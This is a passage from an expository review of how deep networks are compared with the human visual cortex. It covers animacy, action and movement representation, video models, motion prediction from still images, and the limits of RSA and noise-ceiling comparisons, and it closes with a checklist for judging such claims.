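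In another analysis in the same paper, Braunstein and colleagues came closer to testing whether properties are represented separately. For every pair of attributes, they tested whether the two probes' weights were more similar, or more opposed, than expected by chance, and did the same with the human ratings of the two attributes. In CLIP's text encoder, 31.5 per cent of pairs were related in the ratings but not in the probes' weights, and 3.7 per cent were related in the weights but not in the ratings. In the image generator's output, the pattern reversed, with 4.0 per cent related only in the ratings and 20.2 per cent only in the weights. They conclude that CLIP separates attributes that people associate closely.

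I̶t may simply be that the vectors differ in length.

The probes for CLIP had about 120 weights each, those for the generator's output had more than 1,500, and each column of ratings had 1,000 entries. Short vectors are more likely to have a large cosine by chance, so the cosine needed to pass a test against chance is about 0.15 for 120 numbers, 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 1,750. Many pairs could therefore count as unrelated in CLIP only because the threshold was higher there. The paper also gives only totals over all pairs, with no separate result for aliveness and running.

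### Hands, tools and the left lateral cortex

Another study has a much better design but varies action, not movement. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people with fMRI while showing them grey pictures of faces, headless bodies, hands, tools such as hammers, graspable objects such as glasses, and large objects such as beds. They matched the tools, graspable objects and large objects for shape and orientation, and also matched the tools and graspable objects for real-world size.

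The property of interest was whether a thing serves as an action effector. When people rated the pictures for action-related information on a scale from 1 to 7, hands scored 6.3 and tools 5.7. Bodies scored 4.5, faces 3.4, graspable objects 3.3 and large objects 2.9. Hands and tools are therefore similar on action, although they differ in animacy.

In the left lateral occipitotemporal cortex, the areas that preferred bodies, hands, tools and graspable objects lay in that order along the surface, and each overlapped the next. Cortinovis and colleagues measured overlap as the share of the smaller area that lay within the larger one. It was 0.68 for bodies and hands, 0.45 for hands and tools, and 1.0 for tools and graspable objects. In the ventral cortex, no area for a body part overlapped with an area for objects, and large objects produced the strongest response of the object types, whereas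 they produced the weakest in the lateral cortex. The right hemisphere showed no action gradient.

The researchers then compared the response patterns with three RDMs, for animacy, action and shape. For the animacy and action RDMs, a separate group of people arranged pictures by how animate the things were, or by how much people typically use them to act on something else. The shape RDM used the perimeter squared divided by 4π times the area, which is 1 for a circle, 1.27 for a square and 3.85 for a bar ten times as long as it is wide. Correlations between the RDMs ranged from −0.16 to 0.08, so there was almost no overlap to confuse the results.

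Animacy reached the noise ceiling in part of the ventral cortex, while action peaked in the lateral cortex. Across the strip from ventral to lateral cortex, places with a stronger action effect tended to have a weaker animacy effect (a correlation of −0.4). Cortinovis and colleagues tested whether graspability alone could explain the similarity between responses to hands and tools by subtracting the similarity between responses to hands and graspable objects. The difference was positive through most of the lateral cortex. Whole bodies did not show this pattern, and for faces the difference was negative.

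### The same pictures in three kinds of network

Cortinovis and colleagues ran these pictures through two ResNet-50 networks, one trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and one trained to recognise actions in short clips. They also tested a topographic network, which gives each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. This network is trained without labels, with a penalty that pushes neighbouring units to respond alike, and it develops clusters for faces or bodies, as the brain does. The researchers trained five copies from different starting weights.

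In the topographic network, units that preferred body parts and units that preferred objects formed separate clusters. A score measured how much two groups of units shared patches of the network's sheet, with 0.5 meaning no relationship. It was 0.68 for different body parts and 0.74 for different objects, but only 0.51 between body parts and objects. Hands and tools scored 0.59, the same as hands and graspable objects, so the network showed no sign of the link between hands and tools found in the lateral cortex.

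The animacy RDM was dominant in all three kinds of network. The shape RDM came second and faded in the last layers. The action RDM was not significant in any layer of any network, including the one trained on actions. The animacy result agrees with *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, where animacy matched best between brains and networks among the six properties in the main analysis.

Cortinovis and colleagues offer several reasons for the action-trained network's failure. The training labels were broad. For example, "opening" covered both boxes and eyes, which teaches a network little about hands and tools. Such networks may also recognise an action from the look of single frames and make little use of their order. And unlike people, a network only sees tools and never handles them. The researchers suggest training simulated agents that have to grasp and use objects.

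RSA can miss a weak signal, but the null result is more convincing because the count of shared units and the hand–tool comparison also showed no signal. A linear probe for action effectors, trained on body parts and tested on objects, would still be worth running.

None of this measures movement capacity, which a car has and a hammer lacks. The hands, bodies and faces in these pictures all belong to people, who can move, while the hammers, glasses and beds cannot move on their own. An RDM for movement capacity would therefore be almost identical to the animacy RDM, except for any vehicles among the large objects. The "animacy" that dominated the networks could be life, the ability to move, or the look of human skin and limbs.

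The study does establish that networks can match one part of the visual cortex and miss another. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports a similar result. It compared AlexNet with the ventral, lateral and dorsal streams of visual processing, the last of which runs up towards the top of the brain. With an ordinary linear regression, the trained network predicted all three about equally well, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.23. A stricter comparison, based on separate components of the responses, gave 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.047 for the lateral and 0.058 for the dorsal, close to the scores of an untrained network. A regression can therefore predict the lateral cortex passably from features that are organised quite differently.

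### Models trained on video

Parts of the lateral cortex respond more to moving things than to still ones, so networks trained on photographs may not have had the right kind of input. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested 348 image models, 8 video models and some language models. The brain data came from four people who watched 250 three-second clips of human social actions. The researchers used 200 clips to fit a regression from each model's activations to each voxel and to choose the best layer, then predicted the responses to the other 50. For image models, they averaged the activations across seven frames from each clip.

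Video models did better on average than image models in four lateral regions: MT, which responds to motion; the extrastriate body area; a nearby object-selective region; and the rear of the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to social interactions. They had no significant advantage in early visual cortex or further forward in the same sulcus, where the best single model was an image model. Many vision models reached the noise ceiling in the ventral stream, but even the best did much worse in the lateral regions.

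The advantage of video models may not come from motion. All the models trained on Kinetics, a collection of action clips, were video models, and the image models were trained on other collections. The video models may therefore have done better because they saw many more people doing things. The benchmark is also of limited use for studying the capacity to move. Every clip shows people, so neither being alive nor being able to move varies.

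Al-Karkari, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Dynamics Matter for Neural Alignment?*, used a more varied set of 1,102 everyday clips that ten people had watched. Video models again did best in nearly every region, and in MT they scored from 0.70 to 0.90. Image models with an added LSTM, a component that carries information from one frame to the next, scored lowest of all, so a memory for frames does not make up for training on photographs.

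Al-Karkari and colleagues also tested the models on brain recordings from four people who looked at 1,000 photographs. DINOv2, trained on images alone, had the highest score in many regions, but the video models often beat the other image models. These results are more relevant here than those for clips, since a model has to infer from a still picture whether an object can move. The researchers reported the score of each model's best layer, which raises every score somewhat.

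Later work has made the advantage of video look less clear. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many recent models with brain responses to natural videos and found that very different models scored similarly. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) used the recordings for the 1,102 clips and reports that generating what comes next matches the cortex better than processing the video already shown. Prediction may therefore matter more than exposure to motion.

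In *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways*, Bai, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with 1,280 models. They made 2,520 clips in which an abstract object, covered in the same texture as its background, was invisible until it rotated. Video models trained to predict missing parts of natural videos best matched both recordings from macaques and people's ability to recognise the shapes.

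Video models still depend heavily on appearance. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared image and video networks with the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the rough equivalent of the human ventral region. Video networks matched the cortex modestly better than image networks did, mostly in the later part of the response. The researchers then trained decoders on natural videos and tested them on versions that kept the objects' paths but removed texture and shape. The decoders failed for every class of network but not for the monkeys' neurons. A network that recognises movement only when a familiar animal or vehicle is visible has not separated movement from category.

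Video encoders represent motion. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read speed and acceleration from early layers. But these probes measure motion in the input video, not whether an object can move.

Evidence from video training remains indirect for still pictures. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* describes streaks and converging lines that came from a model of MT, and people's MT also responds to photographs of speeding cars or waterfalls. The paper notes that its method cannot distinguish a response to real motion from a response to signs of motion in a still, because it never optimised moving images. The model in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* is trained with self-propelled motion as its label for animacy, so it can't show whether a network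 would learn the two separately.

### Predicting motion from one photograph

Older work trains networks on something much closer to the task, predicting what will move from a single photograph. Walker, Gupta and Hebert (2015), in *Dense Optical Flow Prediction from a Static Image*, trained a network much like AlexNet on about 500,000 frames from videos of human actions. An existing program produced the training targets by measuring optical flow (the direction and speed at which each part of the image moves) over the next five frames. For each cell in a 20 by 20 grid over the picture, the network chose one of 40 typical movements, including staying nearly still.

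Most of a picture doesn't move, so predicting no motion gives a low error when averaged over the whole image. On that measure the network barely beat an older method, with an error of 1.27 against 1.30. In the parts that moved, the correct movement was among the network's top five choices 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the older method and 12.5 per cent for five random choices.

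Walker and colleagues show the network predicting the fall of an ocean wave and the movement of a whole horse, so it was not limited to living things. These are single, selected examples, though, from a project whose videos mostly showed people. Starting from a network already trained to name objects in ImageNet raised the score on moving parts only from 65.1 to 65.8 per cent, so predicting motion did not depend on being taught object names. The network could still have learned to recognise people and horses by itself, because recognising them is useful for predicting what moves.

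In *Im2Flow*, Gao, Xiong and Grauman (2017) trained a network on 700,000 video frames to predict a map of likely motion from a photograph. They then gave a second network both the photograph and the map. Adding the map consistently improved recognition of actions and moving scenes. The map was derived from the photograph alone, so the improvement means that an ordinary network had not extracted all the cues to motion by itself.

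Recent systems predict a range of possible motions, because a single photograph rarely determines what happens next. The method in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) turns one image into a map of the probability that each patch is about to move. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) describes SpelkeNet, which simulates a poke at a point in the picture and predicts what would move. SpelkeNet's maps should give low values to sky, walls and floors. The Flow Poke Transformer in *What If* (2025) predicts how parts of a scene may move when something pushes one of them. *MotionForesight* (2026) adapts a video model to forecast the three-dimensional motion of objects that people are handling.

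These systems answer two questions that are easily mistaken for the one about capacity.

| Picture | Can this kind of thing move? | Is it about to move? | Would it move if pushed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog | yes | yes | yes |
| Sleeping dog | yes | no | yes |
| Parked car | yes | no | barely |
| Cup on a table | no | no | yes |
| House | no | no | no |

A map of what is about to move should be blank for a sleeping dog or a parked car, although both can move. A simulated poke measures something closer to how easily an object can be moved, so a cup scores higher than a car. Averaging the predicted motion over many photographs of each kind of object would come closer to measuring its capacity to move, since some photographs of dogs show a dog about to run and no photograph of a sofa shows it about to move. The average would still depend on how often photographers catch that kind of object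 in motion.

Video generators can produce good pictures and still predict motion poorly. Boduljak, Karazija and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens Next?*, found that leading generators had trouble predicting motion from a single image, even for falling blocks and even after further training on such scenes. A model with almost the same design did better when it produced the paths of points instead of pixels. They attribute the generators' trouble to having to draw every frame. A network's internal activations might therefore contain more information about movement than its videos show. A cross-condition test of a movement probe could check this, both in networks that predict motion and in those that name objects.

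## Judging a comparison between a model and the brain

Researchers who compare networks with the visual cortex often conclude that a network represents animacy or movement "as the brain does". Their evidence is usually one score, such as the correlation between two representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs). A high score can result from a shared way of representing objects, but also from an incidental feature of the pictures. How to interpret a score also depends on noise in the recordings, the choice of brain region and the fitting method.

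### One pixel can match the cortex

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that match the human visual cortex without using the objects in the pictures. They took 910 pictures in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, artificial things and natural inanimate things. They added one pixel to each picture, and its position indicated the category. The pixels for animate categories were near one another and far from the pixels for inanimate ones. Among the animate categories, the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to the pixels for bodies.

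Networks trained on these pictures learned to use only the pixel. They sorted new pictures almost perfectly when the pixel was present and failed when it was missing. Dujmović and colleagues then compared the networks' RDMs with one from fMRI recordings of the human inferior temporal cortex, which covers much of the ventral object-responsive region. The networks that relied on the pixel matched the fMRI RDM as well as normally trained networks did. When the researchers put each category's pixel in a random place, the match became significantly worse.

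The trick works because RSA compares only distances. The cortex responds very differently to animate and inanimate things, and the pixels for the two groups lie far apart, so the RDMs are similar. The researchers placed the pixels using only the ordinary hierarchy of categories, without brain data. Any feature that follows that hierarchy, such as texture or colour, could raise a score in the same way. Claims about animacy are especially vulnerable to this problem because the top level of the hierarchy divides animate from inanimate things.

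The choice of pictures can also determine whether two systems appear to match. In a simpler demonstration, Dujmović and colleagues described each object by two numbers and compared two systems. One measures the distance between two objects, and the other measures the angle between their directions from the origin. Birds and bicycles form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units apart and 76 degrees apart in direction, so both systems separate them. Dogs and aeroplanes form clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction, so the second system barely separates them. A researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would wrongly conclude that the two systems work alike.

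The pixel-reading networks' similarity to the cortex would depend on which pictures were shown. In a parallel experiment with recordings from macaques, networks that relied on a small patch in the pictures stopped matching the recordings when the patch was missing. Some philosophers hold that a representation is nothing more than a pattern of similarities. On that view, the pixel-reading networks really would represent objects as the cortex does, but only for pictures that preserve the similarity.

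Dujmović and colleagues make clear that the simulations don't show that confounds produced the scores in published work. They also consider RSA useful for testing explicit hypotheses, such as one expressed as an aliveness RDM. The risk is greatest when both RDMs come from complicated systems, because nobody knows which features are responsible for the score. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't help if they contain the same confound. The best remedy is a second set of pictures in which the suspected feature no longer follows the categories. If that feature is animal appearance, the set can include lookalike objects, which resemble animals but aren't alive.

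### What a score means under a noise ceiling

Researchers estimate a noise ceiling by measuring how well some people's brain data predict another person's. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, using fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures. The squared correlation at the ceiling was 0.16 (a correlation of 0.40). After the researchers fitted nine trained networks to the brain data, the networks reached an average squared correlation of 0.08 (a correlation of about 0.28), which is about half of what any model could have explained.

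The same raw score can therefore mean very different things in two regions. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports RSA scores comparing the video model V-JEPA 2 with the brains of ten people who watched short clips. The table's first and third rows come from the paper's results for one version of the model, and the second is calculated from them. The last two rows are estimates that assume each person's data is a shared pattern plus independent noise.

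| | Fusiform face complex (ventral) | V3A (dorsal) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's correlation with a person | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| One person's correlation with another | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Model as a share of that | 30% | 85% |
| One person's correlation with the average of nine others | about 0.72 | about 0.40 |
| Model as a share of that | about 24% | about 47% |

The model's raw scores are about equal in the two regions. When they are divided by the agreement between two people's recordings, the score in V3A is nearly three times the score in the other region, but only because people's recordings agree so little in V3A. Using a different reference nearly halves the V3A figure, so a paper that reports a "normalised" score should state what the raw score was divided by.

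Even 85 per cent overstates the match, because a comparison between two people contains noise on both sides, while a comparison between a person and a frozen model contains noise only on the person's side. Under the same assumption about noise, a model that captured the shared pattern exactly would correlate with each person at √0.22, or 0.47. That is more than twice the agreement between two people, so a model can pass 100 per cent on this scale and still miss much of the pattern. When *Only Brains Align with Brains* used linear regression instead of RSA, the best models reached or passed the agreement between people in almost every region, so the benchmark couldn't tell those models apart. Their high scores may be partly due to this difference in noise.

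How a paper summarises its scores also matters. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict fMRI responses from DINOv3. The best voxel reached a correlation of 0.45, explaining 20 per cent of its variance. The average correlation over voxels was 0.09, which explains less than 1 per cent of the variance, up from 0.03 before training. Some of their analyses use a "normalised" score that divides by the highest score obtained, so it peaks at 1 however poor the match is.

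### Fixed and reweighted features

Two networks can contain the same features in different proportions. If a layer in one network has a strong signal for animals and a weak one for colour, and a layer in the other has the reverse, their RDMs will look quite different, although a researcher could convert one into the other by strengthening some signals and weakening others. Feature reweighting makes this adjustment, using the brain data to choose the weights.

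Storrs and colleagues reduced every layer of their nine networks to the 100 directions in which its activations varied most across everyday photographs. They made an RDM from each direction and found the non-negative weights that best reproduced the cortex's RDM. They then combined the layers in the same way and tested the result on people and pictures not used in the fitting.

Before the features within layers were reweighted, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people's brains differ from one another, but afterwards none did. The share of explainable variance that the networks explained rose from about 21 to 48 per cent on average. MobileNet, a small network designed to use little computing power, scored lowest of the nine when untrained and unfitted and highest when trained and fitted, although training as well as fitting contributed to that change.

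A ranking of models by how "brain-like" they are may depend on whether the comparison keeps each network's features fixed or reweights them to fit brain data, a choice that has little to do with the models. Fixed features are right for testing whether a network organises pictures as the cortex does. A high score after reweighting supports only the weaker claim that the network contains the features the cortex uses, because the brain data determined how much weight each feature got. The two methods could give opposite answers for a weakly represented property, and the ability to move may well be one.

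Simulations by Gao and colleagues showed that reweighting also raises the scores of wrong models. In one simulation, the gap between the correct features and a rival set stayed at about 0.03. Reweighting doesn't always improve the fit. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared reweighted features with a control that reduced the features in the same way but ignored the neural data. The reweighted features averaged 0.092 and the control 0.175, and reweighting scored higher than the control for only one of sixteen sets of features. The weights had probably fit noise in the training data. A paper that reports reweighted scores should include a control like this one.

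### Which part of the cortex

Storrs and colleagues also fitted their networks to V1, whose RDMs have little in common with those of inferior temporal cortex. A person's RDM correlated at about 0.38 with the group's average for the same region, but at only 0.16 with the average for the other region. After training and fitting, all nine networks still predicted both regions well, so a good fit to one region is very weak evidence about what kind of region a network resembles.

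*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter test, based on how each region relates to the others. The test measures how similar one person's activity in a region, such as the fusiform face complex, is to the activity of 19 regions in another person's brain, which gives a profile of 19 scores. These profiles were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions, so a profile can identify its region. A model layer gets a profile in the same way, and the correlation between the two profiles measures how closely the layer's relations to the rest of the brain match the region's.

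An invented example with three regions shows what the profile adds.

| Compared with | Early cortex | Ventral cortex | Lateral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's ventral cortex | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Both models score 0.30 on ventral cortex, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them equal. Model A's profile has the same shape as the brain's at half the size, so the two correlate at 1. Model B's profile correlates with the brain's at about −0.1. It predicts ventral cortex, but it predicts everything else as well, so it would be a poor model of what is special about ventral cortex.

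Real models often behave like Model B. Among the 47 image and video models tested, those that matched a given region equally well often had very different profiles. None reached the level of consistency found between human brains. V-JEPA 2 had the highest scores overall, but its profile matched most regions poorly, and the stricter test ruled it out as a model of most of them.

In the study of hands and tools, a test of ventral cortex alone would have missed the networks' failure to match the action pattern in lateral cortex. The profile test covers many regions, but it wouldn't replace a test of a single property, such as movement capacity. It compares all the information in a region at once, so a model could pass it without representing that property.

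### From one object to another

A match between two RDMs doesn't show which property produced it. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* tests a more specific kind of agreement. If the picture changes from a cup to a dog, both the brain's response and the network's activations change, and the paper's four-step method measures whether those changes correspond.

1. Describe the change in a third system, by subtracting its vector for the cup from its vector for the dog. The third system was CLIP reading people's captions, DINOv2 or DreamSim, a model adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity.
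2. Use one regression to predict from this difference how the brain's response will change, and another to predict how the network's activations will change.
3. Use a third regression, trained on individual pictures, to translate the predicted change in the brain into a change in the network.
4. Measure the gap between the translated change and the one predicted directly for the network, and divide it by the average gap after shuffling the picture pairs.

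The score averages this result with that of translating in the other direction, from network to brain. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means agreement no better than for shuffled pairs. To test a single property, the method keeps only the part of each difference that lies along that property's direction in the third system. For a cup and a dog, for example, the animacy score uses only their difference in animacy.

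An artificial example shows the advantage of the new test over a single overall score. An invented brain contained five independent factors, including position, size and colour. One invented network kept only the two position factors, and another kept only the other three. Their RSA scores, 0.57 and 0.72, did not show which factors each network had lost. On the new test, both networks scored about 0.02 for every factor they had kept and about 0.57 for every factor they had lost.

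A third invented network, with no trace of any factor, scored about 0.58 rather than 1, so a score somewhat below 1 is not evidence that two systems share a property. Comparing scores across properties is more informative. The 0.58 figure may not apply to real brain data, which are much noisier.

The real comparison tested three networks trained to name objects against fMRI data from five people. The scores below are averaged over all networks, layers and brain regions.

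| Property | CLIP captions | DINOv2 | DreamSim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Can be held | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Can be ridden | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Part of the gap comes from two invalid tests. A linear read-out from DINOv2 did worse than a constant guess at predicting whether a thing can be held or ridden, so the paper marks both tests as invalid but still includes them in the average. Without them, the averages for holding and riding are about 0.67 and 0.68. The rest needs another explanation, because CLIP's caption vectors predict holding slightly better than animacy and still give 0.73 against 0.40.

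The most likely explanation is that the division between animals and other things is large in both the model and the brain. ImageNet training does not reward a network for representing whether a person could pick something up. The choice of brain regions may also matter, since the study covered early visual areas and areas that respond to objects, faces and scenes, but none chosen for its response to hands, tools or motion.

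These scores don't show that animacy is better preserved than movement capacity. "Can be held" is close to "can be moved", since it includes cups. "Can be ridden" leaves out fish and clouds, which can move. The animacy label records only whether WordNet classes the object as an animal, so its score of 0.39 could reflect animal appearance or even fur. The method would work for movement capacity if researchers supplied labels for it and a balanced set of pictures.

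The result also depends on the third system (CLIP, DINOv2 or DreamSim), which defines the change being compared. In a control, the researcher found an animacy direction separately in the brain data and in each network, without a shared description of the change. The animacy score rose from 0.39 to 0.83, and the scores for holding and riding rose to about 0.9. The 0.39 therefore indicates that the brain and the networks respond in corresponding ways to animacy as the third system defines it. A researcher who looked for animacy in each system independently may not find the same thing.

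### Voxels, viewers and frozen networks

Flaws in the brain recordings alone can produce a low score. A voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, and its signal drifts between scanning sessions. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* simulated the drift by giving a brain and a network identical patterns, then adding a constant offset to each session of brain data. The RSA score fell from 1.00 to 0.29, while the score for changes between pictures barely changed, from 0.04 to 0.06. Networks have no scanning sessions, so this drift affects only the brain data.

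Brain responses can also depend on the task people do in the scanner. Storrs and colleagues used data from volunteers who had practised with the 62 pictures beforehand and tried to memorise them, and who later recognised them with 92 per cent accuracy. In the fMRI data that Raugel and colleagues used, each person saw up to 10,000 scenes while performing a recognition task. *Top-down modulation of visual action perception* used the same eight videos in three tasks, in which people attended to who was acting, which limb they used or what they acted on. It reports distinct effects of the task in the brain areas that respond to observed actions. An image-only network has no equivalent of these effects.

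The model and the brain may not receive the same input. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, people watched three-second clips, while the image models processed each frame separately and the researchers averaged the results over time, which discards the order of the frames. If an image model scores badly in a brain area that responds to motion, the reason may be only that it had no information about motion, so the score doesn't show whether the model represents cars as things that can move.

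Showing still pictures to both the person and the model avoids this problem but doesn't make the two equal, because a person looking at a photograph of a parked car has seen thousands of cars drive away, while many image models have only ever received photographs. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one design on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how well the copies matched the brain, and among all their models the largest ones, trained on the greatest number of everyday photographs, did best. None of the copies was trained on moving images. If an image-trained network fails to match a movement effect in the cortex, the cause may be its design or only its lack of experience with movement.

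### A short checklist

1. Find out which property the labels record, and whether the pictures separate it from the others.
2. Look for a second set of pictures in which texture, colour and background no longer follow that property.
3. Compare the score with the noise ceiling and with an untrained network, and check how the researchers estimated the ceiling.
4. Check whether the researchers reweighted the features. If they did, conclude only that the network contains them.
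5. Apply the conclusion only to the brain regions tested.
6. Give more weight to a test of one named change, such as from rocks to waves, than to an overall match.
7. Compare what people saw and did in the scanner with what the model received.
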